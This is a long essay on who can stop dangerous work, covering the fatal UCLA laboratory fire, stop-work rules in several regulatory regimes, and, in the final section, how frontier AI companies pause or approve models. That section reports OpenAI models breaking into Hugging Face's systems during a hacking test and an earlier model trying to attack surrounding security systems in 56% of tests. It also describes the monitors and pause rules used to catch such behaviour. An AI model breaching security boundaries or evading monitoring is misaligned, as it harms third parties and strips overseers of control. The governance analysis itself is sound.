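Hurley may never have read these instructions. He said he would use a 50 ml syringe to transfer 50 ml, usually didn't clamp the bottle, and pulled the plunger by hand. He had pulled plungers out of syringes a few times himself, though probably never with a chemical that ignites in air. Sangji used several of the same techniques, which Baudendistel took as a sign that Hurley had given her some guidance.

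If so, the defence was right that she had some training, but that training was part of the danger. Harran called this kind of knowledge "lore" that chemists pass from one generation to the next. Eastern's scientists had passed on their mistaken beliefs about drains in the same way.

### Were lab coats compulsory?

Harran said he encouraged people to wear lab coats and that Sangji was wearing one every time he could remember seeing her. Roberts said he went without a coat almost every day and that Harran saw this but never mentioned it. Other members of the group said Sangji often went without one too.

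Harran was reluctant to call lab coats a requirement in his laboratory. "A requirement would imply that there would be some way of me rigorously enforcing," he told Baudendistel. Safety officers also complain that they can't enforce rules on professors, but Harran had much more power over his staff than the officers had over him, because he chose whom to hire and what they worked on.

Norac had a strict rule on lab coats and had issued Sangji five. She presumably wore them there, and if so, her not wearing one at UCLA had more to do with the laboratory's rules than with her own preferences.

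Harran confirmed that he had received the inspection report but said he was not sure what it meant. He suspected that Wheatley had seen people in the student offices rather than at the bench. He also said that Wheatley had told Roberts lab coats weren't required, and Roberts remembered it the same way. In his first interview, Wheatley said he had told Roberts that people had to wear them. In a second interview, he couldn't remember whether he had called wearing them discretionary. He agreed that UCLA had no policy requiring protective equipment, saying, "It's all recommendation."

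The best part of the defence's case is that the safety office's own staff thought they could only recommend lab coats, even though the office's written report to Harran required them. But Harran could have settled the question by calling Wheatley, and he never did. He also knew that tert-butyllithium was hazardous, whatever the university's policy was.

A lab coat might not have saved Sangji. An ordinary one would have covered her sweatshirt, but the manufacturer's chemist called a fire-protective coat "the bare minimum", and her colleague's coat caught fire when he wrapped it around her. The case ended without a trial, so no jury weighed this evidence.

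### A report without a deadline

UCLA's safety office had 55 staff, about 20 of them inspectors, for roughly 2,000 laboratories. William Peck, who managed laboratory safety, told Baudendistel that the office had no authority to enforce its findings. If a PI did not fix a problem, an inspector went back and wrote another report. Peck's director, James Gibson, said inspectors could shut a laboratory if they saw "something serious", but he couldn't recall it ever happening.

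In 2000, Peck identified the most common violations, including missing protective equipment, and listed them in a newsletter for the chemistry department. He looked again about four years later and found the same problems. The office told inspectors to check for them but did not inspect more often. "It was hard to convince the professors that they needed to," Peck said of wearing lab coats and glasses.

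Earlier accidents might also have changed the professors' minds. In November 2007, burning ethanol melted a polyester shirt onto the chest of a graduate student who wasn't wearing a lab coat (Los Angeles Times, *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*). According to Peck, the student's PI dismissed the accident as very minor. UCLA did not report it to Cal/OSHA, which later fined the university (Daily Bruin, 2010). About a week before Sangji's fire, a reaction vessel exploded in another UCLA chemistry laboratory and drove glass into a researcher's face.

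The inspectors at Texas Tech had not known about the dangerous batch, but Wheatley, the inspector at UCLA, noticed the missing lab coats, recorded the problem and then agreed to wait. He had found a problem that probably made Sangji's burns worse, but he knew nothing about the syringe technique that started the fire. He had never reviewed a laboratory's written procedures, and no rule required PIs to show them to him. Harran's laboratory had no written procedure of its own for tert-butyllithium.

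### The two agreements

The Regents settled in July 2012. They accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promised not to deny it in public, and agreed to endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name and follow a detailed safety programme for four years. In return, prosecutors dropped the charges against them, partly because a conviction could have made the whole university system lose research funding and licences, harming thousands of students and employees. The harshest penalties, at the top of an enforcement pyramid, are often hard to use for this reason.

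The safety programme applied only to chemistry and biochemistry laboratories, and its strictest terms only to UCLA. There, the safety office had to order an immediate stop to anything that could imminently cause serious injury. The PI or the safety staff had to remove anyone working without the required protective equipment and record the incident in writing. People working alone could no longer handle liquids that ignite in air. On every campus, new PIs had to finish safety training before running a laboratory. Cal/OSHA could make up to three unannounced inspections a year.

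Under another clause of the agreement, an employee's violation counted as the Regents' own breach only if a campus's vice chancellor for research learned of it and failed to begin correcting it within 30 days. A safety officer could therefore start the 30-day deadline by reporting a stubborn professor to the vice chancellor, and the university faced a penalty of up to $500,000 if it broke the agreement. The clause also gave administrators a reason to prefer not to know about violations.

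UCLA still maintained that the death was "a tragedy but not a crime", in the words of its vice chancellor for legal affairs (Daily Bruin, *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case*, 2012).

Harran made his own deal, a deferred prosecution agreement, on 20 June 2014. Prosecutors would drop the case if he met certain conditions for five years. He had to do 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospital system, pay $10,000 to a burn centre and teach a summer chemistry course for students from inner-city high schools. UCLA said in a statement that his laboratory also had to avoid further material safety violations. He did not plead guilty, but he acknowledged his role as Sangji's supervisor.

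A judge dismissed the case on 6 September 2018, nine months early, because Harran had met all the conditions. Prosecutors objected but would not explain why, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Sangji's sister said the family had planned to speak at the final hearing, and nobody had told them the case could be dismissed early.

### Did the prosecution make laboratories safer?

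UCLA's laboratories improved, but much of the improvement began before the charges. The university wrote new procedures for liquids that ignite in air in February 2009, within weeks of Sangji's death, and doubled its inspections. Its unannounced checks found far fewer problems with protective clothing in 2012 than in late 2010, but prosecutors filed charges only in the last days of 2011. Fear of a prosecution may have helped before then, since Baudendistel was interviewing people by June 2009. Grief, bad publicity and the fines may also have helped.

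Galasso and colleagues found a cut in flammable materials, which suggests that the reforms went beyond paperwork, but they too measured changes after the death rather than after the charges. To isolate the effect of criminal liability, researchers could compare how laboratories changed after December 2011 in California and in states where professors face no similar charge.

Chemists disagreed about how the case affected laboratory safety. Russ Phifer, who ran a registry of certified chemists, told Chemistry World that it had done more for laboratory safety than anything else in 20 years. Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University, thought Harran's agreement would make safety slightly worse by showing that the government wasn't serious about enforcing the law in academic laboratories. Both could be right, since the arrest of a prominent professor may have frightened other PIs in 2011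 and the outcome may have reassured them in 2014.

On reflection, a PI would probably not expect to be prosecuted. The charge requires a death or lasting injury, and even then a case may never reach a prosecutor. The California State Auditor found that Cal/OSHA's investigators had not documented reviews of some workplace accidents or clearly explained why they chose not to refer others. Harran also kept his job and his laboratory. But the years of hearings and publicity were themselves a punishment, and many PIs would make some effort to avoid them.

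The case probably changed universities' incentives more than professors'. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) puts the total cost to the University of California at more than $24.5 million, nearly 250 times the two sets of Cal/OSHA fines combined. A safety director can cite that figure when asking for more inspectors.

Safety staff also gained some leverage over PIs. A professor who ignores a written finding now has reason to worry that a prosecutor will read it after an accident. A finding gives safety staff this leverage only if it states clearly what the PI must do and by when, and Wheatley's did not. The fear of prosecution may also make PIs more anxious to keep problems off the record, as the laboratory members on Eastern's committee were.

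The settlement required a lot of paperwork. Each campus's safety director had to certify compliance twice a year under penalty of perjury, or about 80 certificates from ten campuses over four years. Laboratories had to record the protective equipment they issued and write procedures for a long list of hazardous chemicals, signed by the PI and everyone who used them. A signature is poor evidence that someone follows a procedure, but the settlement also required a new review and the PI's approval before anyone ran a reaction at a larger scale than the approved procedure covered. Sangji had roughly tripled the scale of her reaction, and Harran said he knew she planned to increase it but not by how much.

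## Stop-work powers, embedded representatives and reporting lines

UCLA's settlement required its safety office to stop any work that could imminently cause serious injury. Safety professionals use the term "stop-work authority" for a recognised right to halt an activity at once because it appears unsafe. Some laws give this right to every worker, and others to a named officer or a committee. They also differ in what must happen before anyone can use it, who can reverse the decision and what protects the person who made it. These details matter in a laboratory because the person most likely to notice a danger is often a student who will later need the professor's reference.

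### A right that every worker holds

The US Department of Energy (DOE) hires contractors, including several universities, to run its national laboratories. *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows any contractor employee at these sites to stop work after discovering that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". Employees can also refuse a task of their own if they reasonably believe it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and there is no time to report it in the normal way. They can do either "without reprisal".

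Employees who stop work must do so "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the contractor's approved procedures, so a manager can later argue that someone used the right improperly. The right covers only dangers to employees, so a chemist could not use it just to protect a river from a colleague's solvent. The section that grants the right does not specify who may restart the work.

DOE can enforce the rule by fining contractors up to $121,876 per violation if it indemnifies them against nuclear accidents. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The Secretary of Energy can also order a contractor to stop work, and the order normally stays in force while the contractor asks for it to be changed.

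The University of California manages DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, on a hill above its Berkeley campus. This rule gives these rights to an employee at the laboratory, but not to a colleague running the same reaction on campus.

### Officers whom the law names

Hospitals and medical schools that use radioactive material on patients must have a radiation safety officer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires the licence holder to give this officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to do several things, including "stop unsafe operations". The danger does not have to be imminent. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Title 32* uses nearly identical words. The federal code's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography*, which covers the use of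 radiation to examine things such as welds, includes "stopping of operations when necessary" among the officer's duties.

A university president can rewrite an internal safety policy but cannot take away an authority that federal law requires the university to give its radiation safety officer. Management appoints the officer and could still overrule a decision to stop work, but it would then have to defend itself to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the state agency that issued the licence. The federal requirement is part of the rules for medical uses of radioactive material, which do not cover an ordinary biology laboratory. There, the officer's powers depend on the university's licence and its conditions.

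The medical radiation safety officer's job may soon change. On 21 July 2026, the NRC published a proposal to loosen its medical rules, according to the American Society for Radiation Oncology's *NRC releases proposed changes to Part 35* (2026). Under the NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, hospitals could approve doctors for diagnostic uses themselves instead of asking the agency to amend the licence, so the agency would no longer check each doctor first. The NRC explains in a list of questions and answers that hospitals would have to give the radiation safety officer enough authority to verify those doctors' training.

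Universities that hold select agents, the most dangerous microbes and toxins, must appoint a "responsible official". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) defines this person as having "the authority and control to ensure compliance". The regulations do not expressly mention stopping an experiment, but an official who must ensure compliance and can act "on behalf of the entity" can presumably order a stop. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes the ability to provide "direct input" on changes to operations, personnel and facilities, which is weaker than the power to decide on them.

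The responsible official has more influence than this wording suggests, because the university cannot keep using the agents without an approved one. The government must approve the official after a security check, and the university must tell the government immediately if it loses its official. The university could still replace a troublesome official, perhaps with an approved deputy, but not without the government knowing.

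The government can also suspend the university's registration, and the university must then stop all use of the agents covered by the order. A professor who ignores the official may therefore put colleagues' experiments at risk, which gives them a reason to object.

The chemical hygiene officer has a much weaker position. Under OSHA's laboratory standard, this officer provides guidance but has no power to stop work. A university can add that power in its chemical hygiene plan. The standard requires the plan to identify operations that need the employer's approval in advance, so a university could require approval before anyone transfers a liquid that ignites in air.

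The accidents at Texas Tech, Hawaii and UCLA all involved chemicals, the hazard over which federal law gives safety officers the least power. This doesn't prove that weak powers caused the accidents, because far more laboratories use hazardous chemicals than select agents.

### Committees and workers' representatives

Federal animal welfare rules also let a university's animal care committee suspend an experiment that departs from the approved protocol, if a majority of a quorum votes to do so at a meeting. The university must then tell the government what it did about the problem. University officials can reject an experiment that the committee has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not.

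A professor will find it harder to retaliate against a committee than against one safety officer. But a committee has to meet before it can vote, so this power is better suited to a badly run project than to an emergency in the lab.

In the Australian state of Queensland, workers elect health and safety representatives who, after completing the required training, can direct colleagues to stop dangerous work. According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Ceasing unsafe work*, representatives normally consult the employer first, but they can give the direction immediately if the risk is serious and imminent enough. Either side can then ask for a government inspector or apply to the state's industrial relations commission. This is a sensible way to settle whether a stoppage should stand, because neither the employer nor the representative has the final say.

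| Who may act | Trigger | Who can reverse the decision | What protects the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee of a DOE contractor | Serious danger to employees | Depends on the contractor's procedures | A ban on reprisals, backed by fines |
| Radiation safety officer for medical uses | Unsafe operations | Management, which answers to the licensing agency | Federal law requires the officer's authority |
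| Responsible official for select agents | A breach of the rules (the power is implied) | The university, which answers to the government | The university must report the loss of its official |
| Animal care committee | Departure from the approved protocol | The committee | Members share the decision |
| Trained representative in Queensland | Serious and imminent risk | The industrial relations commission | A legal ban on punishing representatives |
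| Chemical hygiene officer | None in OSHA's standard | – | Nothing specific in the standard |

### Why people keep working

Workers often have the right to stop work but don't use it. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They found that workers may not stop because they fear how others will react, worry about their jobs, or disagree with colleagues about how dangerous the work is. A written policy helped, because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping.

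Focus groups record what people remember and are willing to tell. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports three months of observation at a water utility, where the lead researcher went out with six pipe-repair crews. The researchers counted any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished or handing to someone else. On more than half of the days, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of their jobs.

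An operator called the dispatcher and explained what the job needed, and another crew came later with more people or better equipment. This took little courage, because dispatchers expected such calls and nobody had to justify the decision.

Official safety checklists rarely stopped crews from working. The researcher saw one case where a checklist requirement stopped a job, which was inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer, but the operator knew the requirement without opening the checklist. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to meet. Some ticked these items, while others left them blank or crossed them out, and then they did the job anyway. Stopping would not have made the work safer, because another crew would have arrived with the same tools and faced the same impossible item.

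Havinga and colleagues suggest that organisations should give workers another way to get the job done that they can arrange themselves. This is probably better advice than telling people to be brave. But most of the stops the researchers observed were for ordinary reasons, such as the wrong tools or the end of a shift, and an operator doesn't have to defy a boss to hand over a job that needs a bigger crew. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, crews carried on.

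A graduate student usually has no one else to call. If she stops her experiment, she delays her own thesis, and the professor who decides when to restart it also controls much of her future. The postdoctoral researcher in Hawaii asked good questions about explosive gas mixtures but continued to fill the tank.

A university could offer researchers an alternative, such as a specialist who transfers large volumes of dangerous liquids or a shielded room for work with possible explosives. Eastern's radiation staff did something similar when they packed and moved isotopes for the biologists. The proposal applies a finding about water pipes to chemistry, so a university should try it in a few departments first and count how often people use it.

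Training people to speak up has had disappointing results. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises. Broader teamwork courses for flight crews included such training, but studies have not found that these courses made flying safer.

A formal right to stop work can also hurt the people who hold it. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a student thesis based on six interviews, argues that the schemes work differently from how organisations promote them. Havinga and colleagues point out that many policies create a duty to stop, which lets an employer blame the worker after an accident. Harran and UCLA made a similar argument when they said Sangji had chosen not to wear protective clothing. If a university tells students they can stop any experiment, it should not use that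 right to excuse a professor who never checked the experiment.

### Minnesota's student safety team

Some universities rely on people inside the laboratory to notice problems before anyone has to stop work. At the University of Minnesota, each research group in the chemistry department and the department of chemical engineering and materials science has one or two laboratory safety officers. They are researchers, usually volunteers, who serve for a year or two and pass safety information to their group.

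In 2012 the departments recruited seven volunteers from these officers to form the Joint Safety Team, with mentors from Dow Chemical. Bader (2021), in *The Joint Safety Team at the University of Minnesota, Twin Cities*, calls it an initiative started by students. Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik, in *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, trace the wider movement to Dow's interest in improving academic safety from the bottom up. Students did the work, but two departments and a large company helped them start, and students elsewhere may not have either.

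The University of Minnesota's safety team of graduate students and postdoctorates deliberately left responsibility for compliance with the professors and the safety office. It recommends improvements but cannot close a laboratory itself. According to *Graduate students and postdoctorates lead laboratory safety efforts*, the team planned to carry out its recommendations with the department chairs, the safety office and Dow.

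Its main tool is a walkthrough once a semester. Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives*, describe how safety officers from groups of three or four laboratories visit one another and score each laboratory on 13 items. A score of 1 means an item needs attention, 3 is acceptable and 5 is exemplary. Anyone who gives a 4 or 5 must justify it with a description or a photograph, or the team lowers it to a 3. In one semester, the laboratories in each group have similar hazards, so a visitor may know the equipment. In the other, the groups mix hazards, which brings in people who aren't used to the laboratory's habits.

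The incentives are small. A participating laboratory can win a prize such as $50 towards a group activity, and the best laboratory in each department gets its name on a plaque. Committee members receive $200 a semester. The team also collects reports of near misses and surveys researchers and staff, asking among other things whether they would speak up about unsafe work.

Adrahtas and colleagues analysed ten years of scores and concluded that the team's work generally seems to have improved safety. Laboratories had fewer problems in spring than in autumn. The autumn visits may have helped, but the arrival of new students in autumn could also explain the difference.

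There are good reasons to be cautious about the overall improvement. People inside the two departments and the safety office did the evaluation. Students scored other students, on forms that changed from yes-or-no answers to three grades and then to a five-point scale. The rule on justifying high scores discourages flattery, but a visitor can still give a 3 to something that deserves a 1. The evaluation also didn't compare the two departments with similar ones that had no team.

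An even bigger problem is that neither set of data covers the years before the team existed. The walkthrough scores begin in autumn 2012, when the team started, and the professional inspections that Adrahtas and colleagues used as a check begin in 2015. A rise in scores could therefore reflect better safety, more practice with the form or the general attention to safety that followed the accidents at other universities.

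The model has spread anyway. Martin and colleagues interviewed 16 active teams, nearly all in chemistry or closely related departments. Most had support from safety office staff, and eight from a chemical company. A few avoided the safety office, and some students saw its staff as "the police". Nearly every team thought vocal support from professors was critical. The interviews are useful for anyone starting a team, but they left out teams that had collapsed, which might have had just as much support.

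### Knowledge and independence

A student safety representative knows who skips the goggles and which experiment will run overnight, while an inspector from the safety office may see the laboratory only twice a year. But the inspector is more independent, because the student depends on the professor for a degree and the inspector is paid by someone else.

A university can miss serious hazards if these two people do not talk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the student notices 80% of the serious hazards in her laboratory but mentions only a tenth of those to anyone outside it. The safety office then learns of 8% of the hazards from her. The inspector might find 20% alone. If the student felt safe enough to tell him about half of what she notices, he would learn of 40% from her, twice what he finds alone.

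It is difficult to make a student feel safe reporting a problem, because a professor with six students can often guess who talked. The select agent regulations require the responsible official to give people the contact details of two federal hotlines that take anonymous reports. A university hotline could take anonymous reports about chemicals, but a report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal who made it.

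Minnesota's walkthroughs avoid part of this problem because the visitor understands laboratory work and doesn't depend on the professor whose laboratory she is scoring. She may still score it leniently, because that laboratory's safety officer belongs to the same visiting group and may score her laboratory in turn.

Coordinators who work for a department fall between students and inspectors. Eastern's coordinators were independent of the safety office but not of the professors, so its biologists wanted coordinators with the central administration's authority. Eastern's inspection results do not show which reporting line is better, because the biology and chemistry departments ended up with the same compromise, a departmental coordinator with a partner in the central office.

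A coordinator who reports to both the chair and the safety office could have an insider's knowledge of the department and some protection from the department. The arrangement works only if the two bosses agree on who can discipline the coordinator, since a chair who controls the coordinator's pay can make the reporting line to the safety office meaningless. Martin and colleagues describe several universities' efforts to place safety professionals within departments. They found very little published evidence on how well these efforts worked, though anecdotal accounts suggested that success varied widely.

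### Reporting to the provost or president

*Safe Science* (2014), published by the National Research council, part of the US National Academies, is the most influential guidance on safety in academic laboratories. It recommended that university presidents show that safety is a core value and fund it, and that provosts, the chief academic officers, make a strong safety culture one of the criteria for professors' promotion, tenure and pay. The expert committee behind the advice drew on the experience of other industries, not on a trial at universities.

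Considering safety in tenure decisions would give the university a power over professors that safety offices lack. It would probably work best on junior professors, who have the most to lose. Apart from a raise, the provost has little left to offer a full professor with tenure and large grants.

The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) later advised universities, in its *Recommendations*, to empower students and staff to voice safety concerns to their supervisors, the safety office or a safety committee. It recommends reading about Minnesota's team as a way to do this. Voicing a concern is much weaker than the right that DOE's contractors must give their employees, because the professor can hear the concern and still tell the student to carry on.

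The evidence on where a safety office should report is thin. The explosions at Texas Tech and Hawaii happened under different reporting lines, and neither university's safety office knew about the dangerous experiment.

Reporting lines probably matter more when the office knows about a problem but a professor refuses to fix it. A finance executive can listen to the safety director but has little authority over professors. A vice president for research has more authority but must also bring in research money, and may hesitate to close a well-funded laboratory. The provost influences appointments and tenure. A president can overrule all of them but has little time.

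One compromise would be to leave the office under an executive who has time for it and give the safety director the right to go directly to the president about a serious danger. The 30-day deadline in UCLA's settlement served a related purpose, because it meant a senior administrator who received a report and did nothing would face consequences.

Radiation safety has a more practical arrangement. Guidance from the NRC expects someone at the level of a senior vice president or chief executive to oversee the programme and appoint a representative who takes an active part in the radiation safety committee. The representative needs the authority to delegate resources. If the committee decides that a laboratory needs new shielding, the representative can arrange to pay for it. Many of the recurring faults at Eastern were broken hoods and eyewashes, so a chemical safety committee might benefit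 even more from a member who controls the repair budget.

In their interviews, Martin and colleagues found that deans and vice presidents for research supported student teams less often than safety staff did, but when they did, their involvement seemed to lead to important long-term changes. They could provide money and count advising a team in a professor's evaluation. Those with a background in chemistry seemed more comfortable getting involved. These are impressions from the teams that succeeded, and no measurements of accidents or violations support them.

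### Purchasing, space and money

Stopping an experiment requires someone to intervene while the professor waits to continue. If the laboratory needs permission to start, the professor has to seek it, and the experiment puts no one at risk in the meantime. Under the select agent rules, each person needs government approval before handling an agent, and a registration covers one location, particular agents and particular activities. The university needs approval before making any change. DOE applies the same principle on a larger scale, since a contractor cannot begin work at a site without an approved safety programme.

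Chemical laboratories can usually order most of what they want. A university could hold orders for the most dangerous chemicals until the safety office had checked the written procedure and the user's training. At UCLA, such a check might have led someone to watch Sangji draw up tert-butyllithium before she tried the larger amount. It would also have delayed many competent chemists. Some would probably have borrowed a bottle from the laboratory next door, so the list of restricted chemicals would have to be short.

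A university's control of laboratory space gives it the most influence when a professor arrives or moves. UCLA's settlement required new principal investigators to finish safety training before running a laboratory, so anyone waiting to start work had a strong reason to complete it. The university loses much of this influence once the laboratory has students and experiments under way.

Financial penalties can be more gradual than stopping work, but they don't always affect the person who broke the rule. DOE can reduce a contractor's fee for safety violations, which gives the contractor's managers a reason to care about the rules. The scientist responsible may notice nothing unless those managers pass the cost on. A university that charged laboratories for repeated violations would also have to decide whether to pass the cost on to the scientist responsible, and it would have to exempt faults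 that only its facilities office can repair.

Purchasing controls also miss dangers that come from how people use ordinary supplies. At Texas Tech, the students made the explosive themselves, and the danger came from the size of the batch. In Hawaii, orders for a tank, hydrogen and oxygen could each have looked reasonable to a purchasing officer who did not know that the laboratory planned to put both gases in the tank.

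## Who can delay or stop a model at AI companies

An AI company can require permission before it trains a model, before its own staff use the model, or before customers get it, just as a university can require a chemist to get permission before ordering a dangerous liquid. Most companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists twelve such frameworks. The companies wrote these rules and can rewrite them, but the frameworks are the best public evidence of who has to agree before a model goes ahead.

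### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

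When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, such as trials with outside experts. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause harm, which protections would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then judges whether the protections are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

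The group's power is therefore advisory. Leadership can decide without hearing from it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the members to one-year terms and picks the chair. A university biosafety committee has more formal power, because many experiments cannot start until it approves them.

The advisory group has some influence of its own. It decides whether the framework covers a borderline model, and classifying a model as High or Critical triggers further duties. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group would find it hard to hide that from staff.

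It is less clear who does the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI must have protections against misuse before it releases a High model, and security controls while it develops one. If the danger is cyberattacks, OpenAI also needs protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until the company has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

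OpenAI can lower its own requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on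 hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

During the pause, some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other jobs waited. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. One piece of evidence was a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

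This is much better evidence than a written promise, because OpenAI accepted real delays to its research. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it had specified adequate safeguards, and therefore how long the halt would last. In its 2025 framework, it had not defined the Critical standard and said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. OpenAI did not say in either of its announcements what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers pushed for the pause or the chief executive would have ordered it anyway.

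The August changes also gave staff something close to stop-work authority. Automated monitors cover training runs and tests in which capable models use tools, and all of Astra's tool use. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

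This rule makes stopping the default, so an engineer at OpenAI has to justify letting a flagged run continue, whereas a student who stops an experiment has to justify that decision to her professor. The rule applies to only one suspicious activity at a time, so a safety researcher cannot use it to stop a whole model she thinks is a bad idea. The announcement also leaves open who may restart the work and what happens if the three teams disagree. Monitoring an activity takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. In November OpenAI introduced another tool, Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* page as a new way to "track and stop AI workloads".

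### A board committee with a veto

The strongest formal check at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. OpenAI made promises about this committee in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) when it restructured in October 2025.

The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including in model development. The memorandum explicitly mentions the power to halt only for releases, but the approval right probably also covers a dangerous training run.

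Several provisions protect the committee's independence. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings. When directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, considers this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, which makes it hard for the company to weaken the committee quietly.

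Most of the foundation's directors can still also sit on the company's board. Delaware required only two of them, including the committee's chair, to be off that board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee also can't act on a problem it doesn't know about. It can demand reports from the company's leaders, but the leaders and their staff run the tests and write the reports, so the directors could be as uninformed as the University of Hawaii's safety office was about the gas tank. A safety researcher at OpenAI who loses an argument with the chief executive can report a suspected breach of the framework through a company policy on raising concerns, but neither the framework nor the memorandum gives the researcher a right to put the case to the directors in person.

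### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic began with a firmer promise about training. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this version also required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

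The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept that post and gave it more formal power than OpenAI's advisers have. Staff tested a model and reported on its capabilities, and others in the company commented on the report. The officer and the chief executive then decided together whether the model needed stronger safeguards and whether it could go ahead. Before moving forward, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer's duties included approving both training and release decisions.

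If both people have to agree on a joint decision, each has a veto, but the policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, rather than to a safety specialist from outside the research hierarchy. Someone that senior can get people to follow instructions, which Eastern's coordinators could not do. But he has a stake in the research he oversees, much like the chemistry chair at Texas Tech, who ran his own laboratory.

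Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a roadmap for the company's safety work, regular Risk Reports, and rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

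The new version relies more on disclosure. Outside reviewers are harder for a company to pressure than its own employees, and a critical review could embarrass Anthropic in front of customers and governments. But a review delays a model only if someone with decision-making power acts on it. Under the old pause commitment, a safety team could have made a simpler argument by pointing to the missing protection and asking the company to keep its word.

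### Google DeepMind's thinner rules

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), when a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument with evidence that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

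That phrase could describe a committee of independent experts or a meeting of product managers. Google (2026), in its annual report on AI responsibility, identifies the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch reviews. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

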